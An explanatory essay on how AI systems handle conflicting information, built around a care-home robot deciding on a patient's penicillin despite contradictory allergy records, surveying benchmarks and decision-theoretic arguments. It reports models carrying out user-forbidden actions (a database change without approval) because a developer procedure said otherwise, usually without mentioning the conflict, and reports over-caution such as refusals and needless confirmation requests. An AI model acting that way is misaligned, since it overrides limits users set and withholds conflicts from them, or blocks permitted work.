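A model's information can conflict in three ways. Its training texts may disagree, which *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes as a source of unstable answers. Two documents in its *context* (the text supplied with a question) may disagree, as Ana's records do. The context may also contradict what the model learned in training, as it would if someone gave the care home's robot a leaflet claiming that amoxicillin is safe for people with a penicillin allergy.

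Experiments on the last kind of conflict have given very different results. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two of these experiments. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in a passage, and models kept their trained answer 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues supplied fluent passages arguing for a false answer, and models followed the passage 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the false evidence. It also cites a study by Sun and colleagues in which plausible conflicting text cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 89% to 34% on questions that depended on trained knowledge.

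Whether a model should follow the document depends on the situation, because the document may be newer than the training data. The more useful question is whether the model tells the user about the conflict. In November 2026, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested this with five recent models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They prepared their material in four steps:

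1. They took 150 multiple-choice questions on psychology, economics and health, and kept the 142 that had a believable wrong answer.
2. They kept the 86 of these that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, so that each false document would contradict something the models had learned.
3. Another language model, which did not know the right answer, wrote a document arguing for the wrong one.
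4. It then rewrote the document in three styles, from a casual social media post to a scientific article.

In the first experiment, each model read a document written like an encyclopedia article, then answered the question and briefly justified its answer. Luo and colleagues also included questions from two older sets. In most sets, the models chose the document's false answer more often than the true one. Only about a third of the justifications mentioned a conflict, and GPT-5.4's did so most often.

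Answers that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to be correct, but Gemini and Qwen sometimes mentioned it and still gave the false answer. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the justification for the user. Chat programs often hide the reasoning, so a user might never learn of the conflict.

The second experiment used more realistic tasks, such as updating personal notes or drafting an official leaflet from the false document. The models detected conflicts about equally often in personal and public tasks, although Luo and colleagues had expected a careful model to object more when the public would rely on the result. Plausibility mattered far more, with the models flagging almost all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error, while Claude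 Sonnet 5 more often refused.

Luo and colleagues tested models without special instructions, so they did not measure how much it would help if a company told its model to check documents against what it has learned. The plausibility ratings came from the models themselves, and a language model judged whether each answer mentioned a conflict. The models still reported some conflicts when the documents were true, but much less often, so most of the warnings were responses to the false claims.

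Accepting the document without comment resembles the "recency-prejudice" that Perlis criticised in theories of belief revision, but it is worse for users because they don't find out there was anything to revise.

Sometimes a user wants a language model to accept a false premise for the sake of argument. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer, the model must set aside one learned fact, that Paris is in France, and keep another, that the tower is in Paris.

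Their main tests of commercial models asked about causes. For instance, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were told to assume that excessive rain makes deserts expand, then asked whether it promotes the growth of cacti. The models were right at least 90% of the time when the premise agreed with what they had learned, but only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, when it contradicted that. The questions were somewhat ambiguous, since the instructions invited the models to "extrapolate beyond the given context", yet a model could lose marks for using real knowledge about rain.

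Yamin and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on an invented network of facts. Models given counterfactual questions only later in training learned shortcuts, such as repeating a word from the premise, while those given them from the start approached 100% accuracy. At least in this simple setting, the difficulty therefore seems to come from training rather than from a fixed limit of the models' design.

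### A language model inside a paraconsistent logic

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, combine a language model with a logic in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. The program reasons with the logic and gets truth values for simple statements, such as "Valium is a sedative", from the model. It asks the model separately whether it can verify each statement and whether it can refute it, repeats each question, and takes the majority answer.

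The pair of answers becomes the truth value. A statement that the model can verify and not refute counts as true, and one that it can refute and not verify counts as false. If it can do both, the value is "both", and if it can do neither, the value is "neither". These correspond to Belnap's four values. (The full system has nine values, because it also allows for a question that gets no usable answer, but this never happened in the experiments.)

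Allen and colleagues tested the paired questions on 800 factual claims, half of them true, with six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 30% of the values were "both", meaning that a model's output labeled the same claim as verified and refuted. On one of the two sets of claims, the GPT models produced "both" 59% of the time and the Claude models 20%. This large a difference suggests that "both" often reflects how a particular model responds to the prompts rather than a real dispute about the facts.

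When the program ignored the values "both" and "neither", it scored about 0.06 higher on a standard 0-to-1 measure of accuracy than when it asked a single true-or-false question. But it then gave a definite verdict on only about 54% of the claims, while the single-question method gave one on all of them. Some of the improvement may come from skipping hard cases. A fairer comparison would let the single-question method skip the same number of claims.

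The main demonstration, which resembles the care home example, uses a knowledge base about medicines with 200 facts and 28 rules, some of them deliberately false. One false rule was that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives that includes Valium, are not addictive. The program derived 712 further statements and asked GPT-4o about each. It concluded from the false rule that Valium is not addictive. GPT-4o refuted this, and the program recorded the contradiction and continued.

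It found 92 contradictions, including one for each of 25 opioids that a rule had declared non-addictive. Each contradiction affected only the statements involved and pointed to a rule that somebody should check. An ordinary consistency check might have missed these errors, because a false rule may not contradict anything else in the knowledge base. The run took less than 13 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for GPT-4o.

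### What soundness guarantees

Allen and colleagues prove that their system is *sound* and *complete*. Soundness means that whatever the program can prove from some premises follows from them in its logic. Completeness means that the program can prove everything that follows from them. Both properties hold even though a language model's answers are unreliable, because the program stores the first value it gets for each statement and never queries the model about that statement again. The model's answers therefore amount to one fixed assignment of truth values, and the logic's existing proofs of soundness and completeness already covered every possible assignment.

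The guarantee covers only the steps from values to conclusions, so it would hold just as well if the program chose the values by tossing coins instead of consulting a model. If GPT-4o wrongly verified that a drug was safe, the program would reason correctly from a false statement, and the mistake would remain until somebody cleared the stored value.

The guarantee also does not make the model's answers compatible with each other. In the logic, "Valium is addictive" and "Valium is non-addictive" are unrelated statements unless someone adds a rule connecting them. A model could verify both, and the program would find no contradiction.

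For the care home, the hybrid could help with general medical rules. If someone had entered a rule that amoxicillin is safe for people with a penicillin allergy, a good model would probably refute what followed from it. But a model has learned nothing about Ana, so it should neither verify nor refute the statement that she is allergic to penicillin. Allen and colleagues suggest supplying relevant documents with each question, which would give the model both records. It might then answer "both", which would accurately report that the records disagree but would not show which one is right.

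## How should a system act while its information conflicts?

The robot can suspend judgement about Ana's allergy, but it must still either give her the penicillin tablet or not. Doing nothing leaves her infection untreated, so the robot needs a reason for that choice too.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

A well-known argument from the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti holds that conflicting commitments lead to bad actions. It treats a degree of belief as the price someone would pay for a bet. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone is 51% confident that a statement is true and also 51% confident that it is false, so they will pay 51 cents for a bet on either answer that returns $1 if it wins. A bookmaker sells them both bets for $1.02. Exactly one bet wins, so they get back $1 and lose two cents whatever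 happens.

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, de Finetti called degrees of belief *coherent* if nobody could use them to make a Dutch book. Degrees of belief that break the rules of probability are incoherent, and the Dutch book argument's conclusion is that people ought to follow those rules.

A robot that fully accepted both of Ana's records would do even worse than the person in the example. It would pay up to $1 for a bet that she is allergic and up to $1 for a bet that she is not, so it could spend $2 and get back only $1.

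Supporters of the Dutch book argument take the guaranteed loss as a sign that the agent's beliefs are bad guides to action in general, so they think the argument applies to the care home even though no bookmaker visits it. The link between guaranteed losses and bad guidance is a theme of the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's book on Dutch books.

A better reply is that a robot with contradictory records can reject the *Package Principle*, which the argument needs according to *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013). Under this principle, an agent that ought to pay one price for one bet and another price for a second ought to pay the sum for both. The robot might rely on the hospital's record for one purpose and the doctor's for another, but never on both at once. If offered both bets for $2, it would refuse because it would see that only one could win.

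This defence works only if the robot notices that the two bets conflict and remembers what it has already bought. A bookmaker could sell it one bet on Monday and the other on Tuesday. If the robot has forgotten Monday's bet, or if two robots use the same knowledge base and bet separately, the loss returns.

However, preparing for two incompatible possibilities is not always a mistake. A traveller who packs both a sweater and a swimsuit carries something she will not need, but she is ready for either cold or warm weather. She would be exploited only if the two together cost more than they could be worth to her.

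Inconsistent records also need not make a robot's degrees of belief incoherent. The robot can store both records and still assign a 30% probability to the allergy and 70% to its absence. These add up to 100%, so a bookmaker cannot use them to construct a set of bets that the robot is sure to lose. Coherent beliefs can still lead to bad decisions, because a robot that is completely certain of a false record that Ana has no allergy is coherent and may harm her.

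### Five policies for one tablet

A designer could give the robot any of these policies:

| Policy | What the robot does for Ana | When the policy goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Act only on sceptical conclusions | It depends on what the robot does without an instruction | The records settle too little |
| Trust one source | It withholds penicillin if it trusts the hospital, and gives it if it trusts the doctor | The trusted source is mistaken |
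| Take the least harmful option | It gives her another drug | The safe option is expensive or less effective |
| Ask | It calls someone who can settle the matter | Nobody answers, or the robot asks too often |
| Act reversibly | It gives her another drug tonight and reconsiders tomorrow | The first step cannot be undone |

The first policy can lead to opposite actions, even though it sounds cautious. Sceptical conclusions hold on every admissible reading of the records, and neither "Ana is allergic" nor "Ana is not allergic" does. If the robot gives every prescribed drug unless it has a sceptical reason to withhold it, Ana gets the penicillin. If it gives a drug only when it has a sceptical conclusion that the drug is safe, she does not. The designer has to decide whether giving a drug or withholding it requires proof, because the logic does not determine this.

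Trusting one source works well when there is a good reason to rank it above the others. *TEPA* (2026) includes a test in which new facts replace old ones. A program that kept only the latest entry for each fact answered correctly 89% of the time, compared with 58% for a program that kept every entry. But if Ana's two records both describe her present condition, there is no such reason to prefer the newer one.

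The last three policies can all lead the robot to give Ana a drug other than penicillin, but for different reasons. That drug is the least harmful option if the robot considers only the worst possible result. The choice is also fairly reversible, since the staff can switch to penicillin the next day. A robot that calls first may also give it, but only if it learns that Ana is allergic.

### Working out the costs

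To compare these choices, suppose we give each one a loss, a number for how bad its result is. Giving Ana penicillin has a loss of 100 if she is allergic and 0 if she is not. Another drug has a loss of 2 in either case, because it is more expensive and works less well. A call that settles whether she is allergic has a loss of 0.5, for staff time and delay. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

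If p is the probability that Ana is allergic, the expected costs are:

- Give penicillin: 100p
- Give another drug: 2
- Call first: 0.5 + 2p

The last formula adds the cost of the call to the cost of the other drug, which the robot will need only if Ana turns out to be allergic. At a 30% chance of allergy, the expected costs are 30, 2 and 1.1, so the robot should call.

| Chance that Ana is allergic | Give penicillin | Give another drug | Call first |
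|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 2 | 0.502 |
| 2% | 2 | 2 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 30 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 75% | 75 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 90 | 2 | 2.3 |

Calling is better than giving penicillin when 0.5 + 2p is less than 100p, so when p is above about 0.5%. It is better than giving the other drug when 0.5 + 2p is less than 2, so when p is below 75%. The robot should therefore call when p is between about 0.5% and 75%.

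The records do not show how likely Ana's allergy is, and the robot may have no good way to estimate it. But the robot does not need an exact figure to decide what to do. A nurse who puts the chance at 5% and another who puts it at 60% should both make the call.

The result depends on the costs and on the chance of getting an answer. If the call cost more than 1.96, it would never be worth making, because it saves at most that much. Suppose the robot will give Ana the other drug if nobody picks up. At a 30% chance of allergy, the call is then worth making only if the chance of an answer is above about 36%.

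The answer must also be reliable. If the person on the phone is wrong 1% of the time, the expected cost of calling at a 30% chance of allergy rises from 1.1 to about 1.4. Above an error rate of about 3%, the robot would do better to give the other drug without calling. A small error rate matters because some errors would lead the robot to give penicillin to someone allergic.

A robot that considered only the worst case would give the other drug without calling. The worst possible loss is 100 for penicillin, 2 for the other drug, and 2.5 for calling, since the robot might call and then need the other drug anyway. This rule needs no probabilities, but at a 30% chance of allergy its average loss is 0.9 higher than that of calling. If a night without treatment would mean a loss of more than 2 for Ana, doing nothing is worse than giving her the other drug, whether or not she is allergic.

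### News that silently overturns a memory

The calculation assumes that the robot has already detected the conflict. Assistants built on language models often have to detect it first. Many store notes from earlier conversations, and a later remark can make a note out of date without mentioning it. For example, a user might tell an assistant that they cycle to work every day, then months later mention having broken a leg. Neither statement negates the other, but the assistant should not plan a cycling route for the coming week.

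In *STALE* (May 2026), Chao, Bai and colleagues built a test from 400 such scenarios. One language model wrote pairs of statements, another checked them, and human experts reviewed and edited them. The researchers turned each statement into a conversation and hid the two conversations among many unrelated ones. In half the scenarios, both statements concern the same fact, such as where the user lives. In the rest, a change in one fact affects another, as the broken leg affects the commute.

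Each scenario comes with three questions:

1. A direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
2. A misleading request that takes the old fact for granted, such as a maintenance plan for the bicycle that the user rides every day.
3. An ordinary request that mentions neither fact, such as a commuting plan for this week.

The best off-the-shelf model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 55.2% of these tests. The following scores average the two kinds of scenario:

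| System | Direct question | Misleading request | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22% | 63% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59% | 3.8% | 31% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | 2% | 23% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68% |

Gemini usually identified a fact as out of date when asked about it, but mostly went along with requests that assumed the fact was still true. A user who has forgotten to mention a change is likely to make this kind of request.

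Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the most successful of five existing memory programs. Even when LightMem had retrieved the newer conversation for an ordinary request, its answer was wrong 78.6% of the time. It had stored the old and new facts side by side without determining whether the new one replaced the old.

CUPMem, the researchers' prototype, makes this decision when it stores new information. A language model compares the new fact with older ones that it might affect, including facts on other topics. It then either keeps each old fact, marks it as stale, replaces it, or marks the current state as unknown. When a user later asks a question, the program answers from the facts still active. This raised the score of GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, from 8.7% to 68%.

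Most of the improvement was on direct questions and misleading requests. On ordinary requests, CUPMem reached 37.5%, well below Gemini's score without it. A system can correctly label a memory as stale and still give advice that depends on it.

Some of the expected answers are debatable. In one scenario, a user who has got used to life in Portland later mentions that dry heat drove a bark scorpion indoors and into a boot. The researchers take this to show that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user might be on holiday, and a careful assistant could reasonably ask. The example resembles a default assumption more than the strict incompatibility that the paper's definition requires.

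### Later scores on STALE

Later work has raised the scores, though differences in set-up make them hard to compare. In August 2026, Sun and He reported in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* that a system that checks each answer before the user sees it scored 73.6% on all 400 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 5 writes a draft, then the system lists what has changed in the user's life and tests whether the draft still depends on the old facts.

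Starting from the changes matters because a draft rarely states its outdated assumption. A list of weekend activities in Seattle can assume that the user lives there without saying so. When Sun and He had models look for outdated assumptions by reading the drafts, the models found 44% to 100% of them in answers to direct questions and misleading requests, but only 6% to 38% in answers to ordinary requests.

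Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna in November with their own prompts and a different judge. The model scored 69.8% when given the conversation history directly. Four programs that stored the history and retrieved selected parts scored between 36% and 57%. Giving the model the history used about 238,000 tokens (pieces of text) per question, while the programs used fewer than 7,000. Most of the programs took far longer to run, however, because they had to process the history first.

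CUPMem's score varies widely, evidently because it depends a great deal on the model behind the program and the details of the test. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran it with a stronger model on 60 of the harder scenarios, where one change affects another fact. It scored 80.6% and used nearly two million tokens per scenario. In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026), it scored 51.7% on STALE, almost the same as that paper's own system.

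### Conflicts with no right answer

In STALE, the newer information is supposed to win. Ana's records are different, because nothing in them shows which is right. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, built a benchmark for such cases in August 2026, called TANGLE. Its 541 cases concern 40 invented people and fall into three groups:

| Kind of conflict | Cases | Example | Average score out of 20, from two judges |
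|---|---|---|---|
| A preference depends on the situation | 193 | Greg prefers to talk in person in some work situations and to get detailed messages in others | 14.8 and 15.0 |
| Two or more sources disagree | 227 | A written insurance policy has one rule for claims, but someone has promised an exception | 11.9 and 11.6 |
| Behaviour keeps changing | 121 | Someone repeatedly adopts a strict sleep schedule and abandons it | 10.8 and 10.1 |

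The user's request leaves out the information that would resolve the conflict. For example, someone might ask how best to reach Greg without mentioning his situation. Since several answers could be reasonable, Yang and colleagues scored how well each response handled the conflict. Two language models gave it up to four points on each of five criteria: noticing the conflict, explaining it, expressing a suitable degree of confidence, asking a useful question, and staying faithful to the stored memories.

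Five models took the test, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best averaged below 15 out of 20. All five scored lowest on asking a useful question. When a person's behaviour kept changing, the models described the history accurately, scoring about 3.5 out of 4 for faithfulness, but they scored only about 0.7 for asking a useful question and at most 1.03 for confidence. For example, they would recount how often someone had given up a sleep schedule, then recommend another as if it would last.

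These scores come from models that received all the relevant memories. In another test, memory programs first had to extract them from long conversations. Letta preserved the whole conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, and two others in fewer than half. If a program keeps the hospital's record and loses the doctor's, a model that relies on its notes cannot detect the disagreement.

Yang and colleagues also tried fixed rules. Three of these chose the newest memory, the majority or a preferred kind of source, and always produced an answer regardless of why the memories conflicted. The majority vote was tied in 28% of the cases where they used it. Two other rules were always to ask before recommending anything and always to give a conditional answer. A program that looked for opposing words found only 18% of the conflicts.

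Their alternative is to choose an action for each case. A model first identifies what is uncertain and selects one of six actions, then writes a reply that carries it out:

| Action | What the robot might do about Ana |
|---|---|
| Commit | Follow one record, if there is good reason to trust it |
| Give a conditional answer | Tell the nurse that penicillin is suitable only if the doctor's record is right |
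| Clarify | Ask Ana whether she has ever reacted to penicillin |
| Verify | Ask for a skin test, or check where the hospital's record came from |
| Defer | Postpone the dose until somebody has decided |
| Make a reversible trial | Start with another drug and review the choice tomorrow |

The instructions are to pick the least cautious action that the evidence justifies, and to be more cautious when a mistake would do more damage. Yang and colleagues tested three models with these instructions and when answering directly. With the instructions, all three matched their advice to the evidence better. Claude Sonnet 5 clearly benefited, but Gemini's answers also covered less of what the user needed, so its overall result hardly changed.

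TANGLE's scoring rewards doubt and questions, and every case contains a conflict that the memories cannot resolve. The benchmark therefore does not measure how often a model would ask needless questions when the memories were clear. It also assigns no penalty for asking. In the care home example, a question with a penalty of 0.5 is worth asking if the chance of allergy is 30%, but not if it is 0.1%.

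### When a memory contradicts a procedure

Some conflicts are about what to do, and more facts would not settle them. Suppose Ana has asked the robot never to change her medicine without consulting her daughter, but the care home's written procedure is to substitute another drug at once when allergy records conflict. Neither instruction is false, so the robot needs a way to determine which one has priority.

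Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, tested how three models with publicly downloadable weights handle conflicting information. Each of 52 scenarios contained a note from the user's stored history, a conflicting procedure from the developer, and a task that favoured neither. In one example, the note gave one server address for installing a program and the procedure required another. Across 1,383 runs, Pandey varied the order of the two texts and recorded which one each model followed.

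The models followed the procedure in 28% to 97% of the runs where one source clearly prevailed, depending on the model and the kind of conflict. Both extremes came from conflicts about permission, where the procedure required an action that the user had forbidden, such as changing a database without approval. GPT-OSS-20B usually obeyed the user, while Llama-3.3-70B almost always carried out the forbidden action.

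In conflicts about facts and working methods, all three models also followed the procedure more often when it was closer to the task. A paragraph's position is a poor reason to prefer it, and users would not know that the position had influenced the decision.

Pandey added an instruction that procedures take precedence over memories. It helped the two larger models follow the procedure, but GPT-OSS-20B carried out the forbidden action in 90% of permission conflicts, up from 28% without the instruction. This is dangerous because a company might add such an instruction to settle trivial disagreements about formatting, and so remove a limit that the user had set on irreversible actions.

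The model did not mention the conflict in 89% of runs, partly because in nearly two thirds of runs it acted through a software command, almost always with no accompanying text. Still, a user who sees only the finished action has no chance to object beforehand. Pandey recommends following the more restrictive instruction when an action is irreversible, since people can usually recover from a delay but often can't recover from the action.

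One person wrote all the scenarios, and the models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to newer systems. The side effect of the ranking suggests more generally that a rule about which source to trust needs exceptions for irreversible actions.

### Deciding what enters a shared memory

A mistake spreads further when several agents share a memory. If one care-home robot wrongly stores "Ana is not allergic", another may read it and repeat it in its own notes. A third could then count the copy as a second, independent report.

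In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (September 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues studied how a system should act while its information conflicts. Teams of six agents received information from various sources and proposed claims for a shared store. For each claim, a policy either admitted it, asked for more evidence, kept it private or made no decision. Another model then answered a question using only the store. The researchers ran 100 invented scenarios with each of four models, including Claude Opus 5.

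When the store contained one false claim and no competing true one, the final model had no other source and repeated the false claim 97% to 99% of the time. When the store also contained a competing true claim, only 15% of answers gave the false claim alone, and another 29% mentioned both. The visible contradiction therefore protected against error, but less so when several false claims accumulated. This evidence comes from one type of scenario, in which an authoritative source later confirmed the truth.

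Keeping false claims out without losing true ones was difficult. Policies that required two independent sources admitted 12% to 31% of false claims but only 5% to 13% of true ones. They rejected most copies, and many true claims arrived as copies or from a single source.

The most successful practical policy admitted uncontradicted claims from sources marked as authoritative. Under this policy, the final model gave the true answer in 58% to 65% of cases and a false one in 6% to 9%. But because the policy depended on the label, the final model repeated a false claim 70% of the time when the claim reappeared in different words under an authoritative label.

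Even perfect knowledge of who copied whom would not have been enough to separate true claims from false ones. Li and colleagues gave one policy this information, which no real system would have. The policy rejected all copies, true or false, and admitted 95% of false claims that had a second, independent source. Two clerks can separately make the same mistake, so their agreement supports a claim but doesn't prove it.

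### False confidence and needless caution

A system can fail by acting on bad information or by refusing to use good information. Xiong and colleagues show both failures with agents that leave a team and return after its plans have changed. In one test, an agent that discarded all its old notes avoided every outdated fact but lost every fact that was still valid. Agents that restored all their notes kept both the valid and the outdated facts. The researchers' own system checked each note, and kept 93% to 98% of the valid information while rejecting at least 98% of the outdated information.

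False confidence can do more harm in a better model. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) points out that a larger model has more accuracy to lose when it relies on an outdated memory, because it would more often have been right without it, whereas a weak model might have failed anyway.

Excessive caution can also raise the expected cost. Suppose that 300 residents each need penicillin, and each has a 0.1% chance of an allergy that their records do not show. With the earlier costs, giving them all the drug without calling has an expected cost of 30. Calling about every resident first would cost about 151, nearly all of it for the calls. The staff might also start to ignore the robot's calls, including the one about Ana. Sun and He ran into a mild form of excessive caution when they let a language model decide what to do about outdated facts. It often asked the user for confirmation after the system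 had established that something had changed, so they replaced its decisions with fixed rules.

A robot could avoid many needless calls by first checking whether the answer might change what it does. If the doctor has prescribed Ana a drug unrelated to penicillin, the conflict between her records doesn't affect tonight's tablet. The robot can give her the tablet on time and leave a note asking someone to check the records in the morning.
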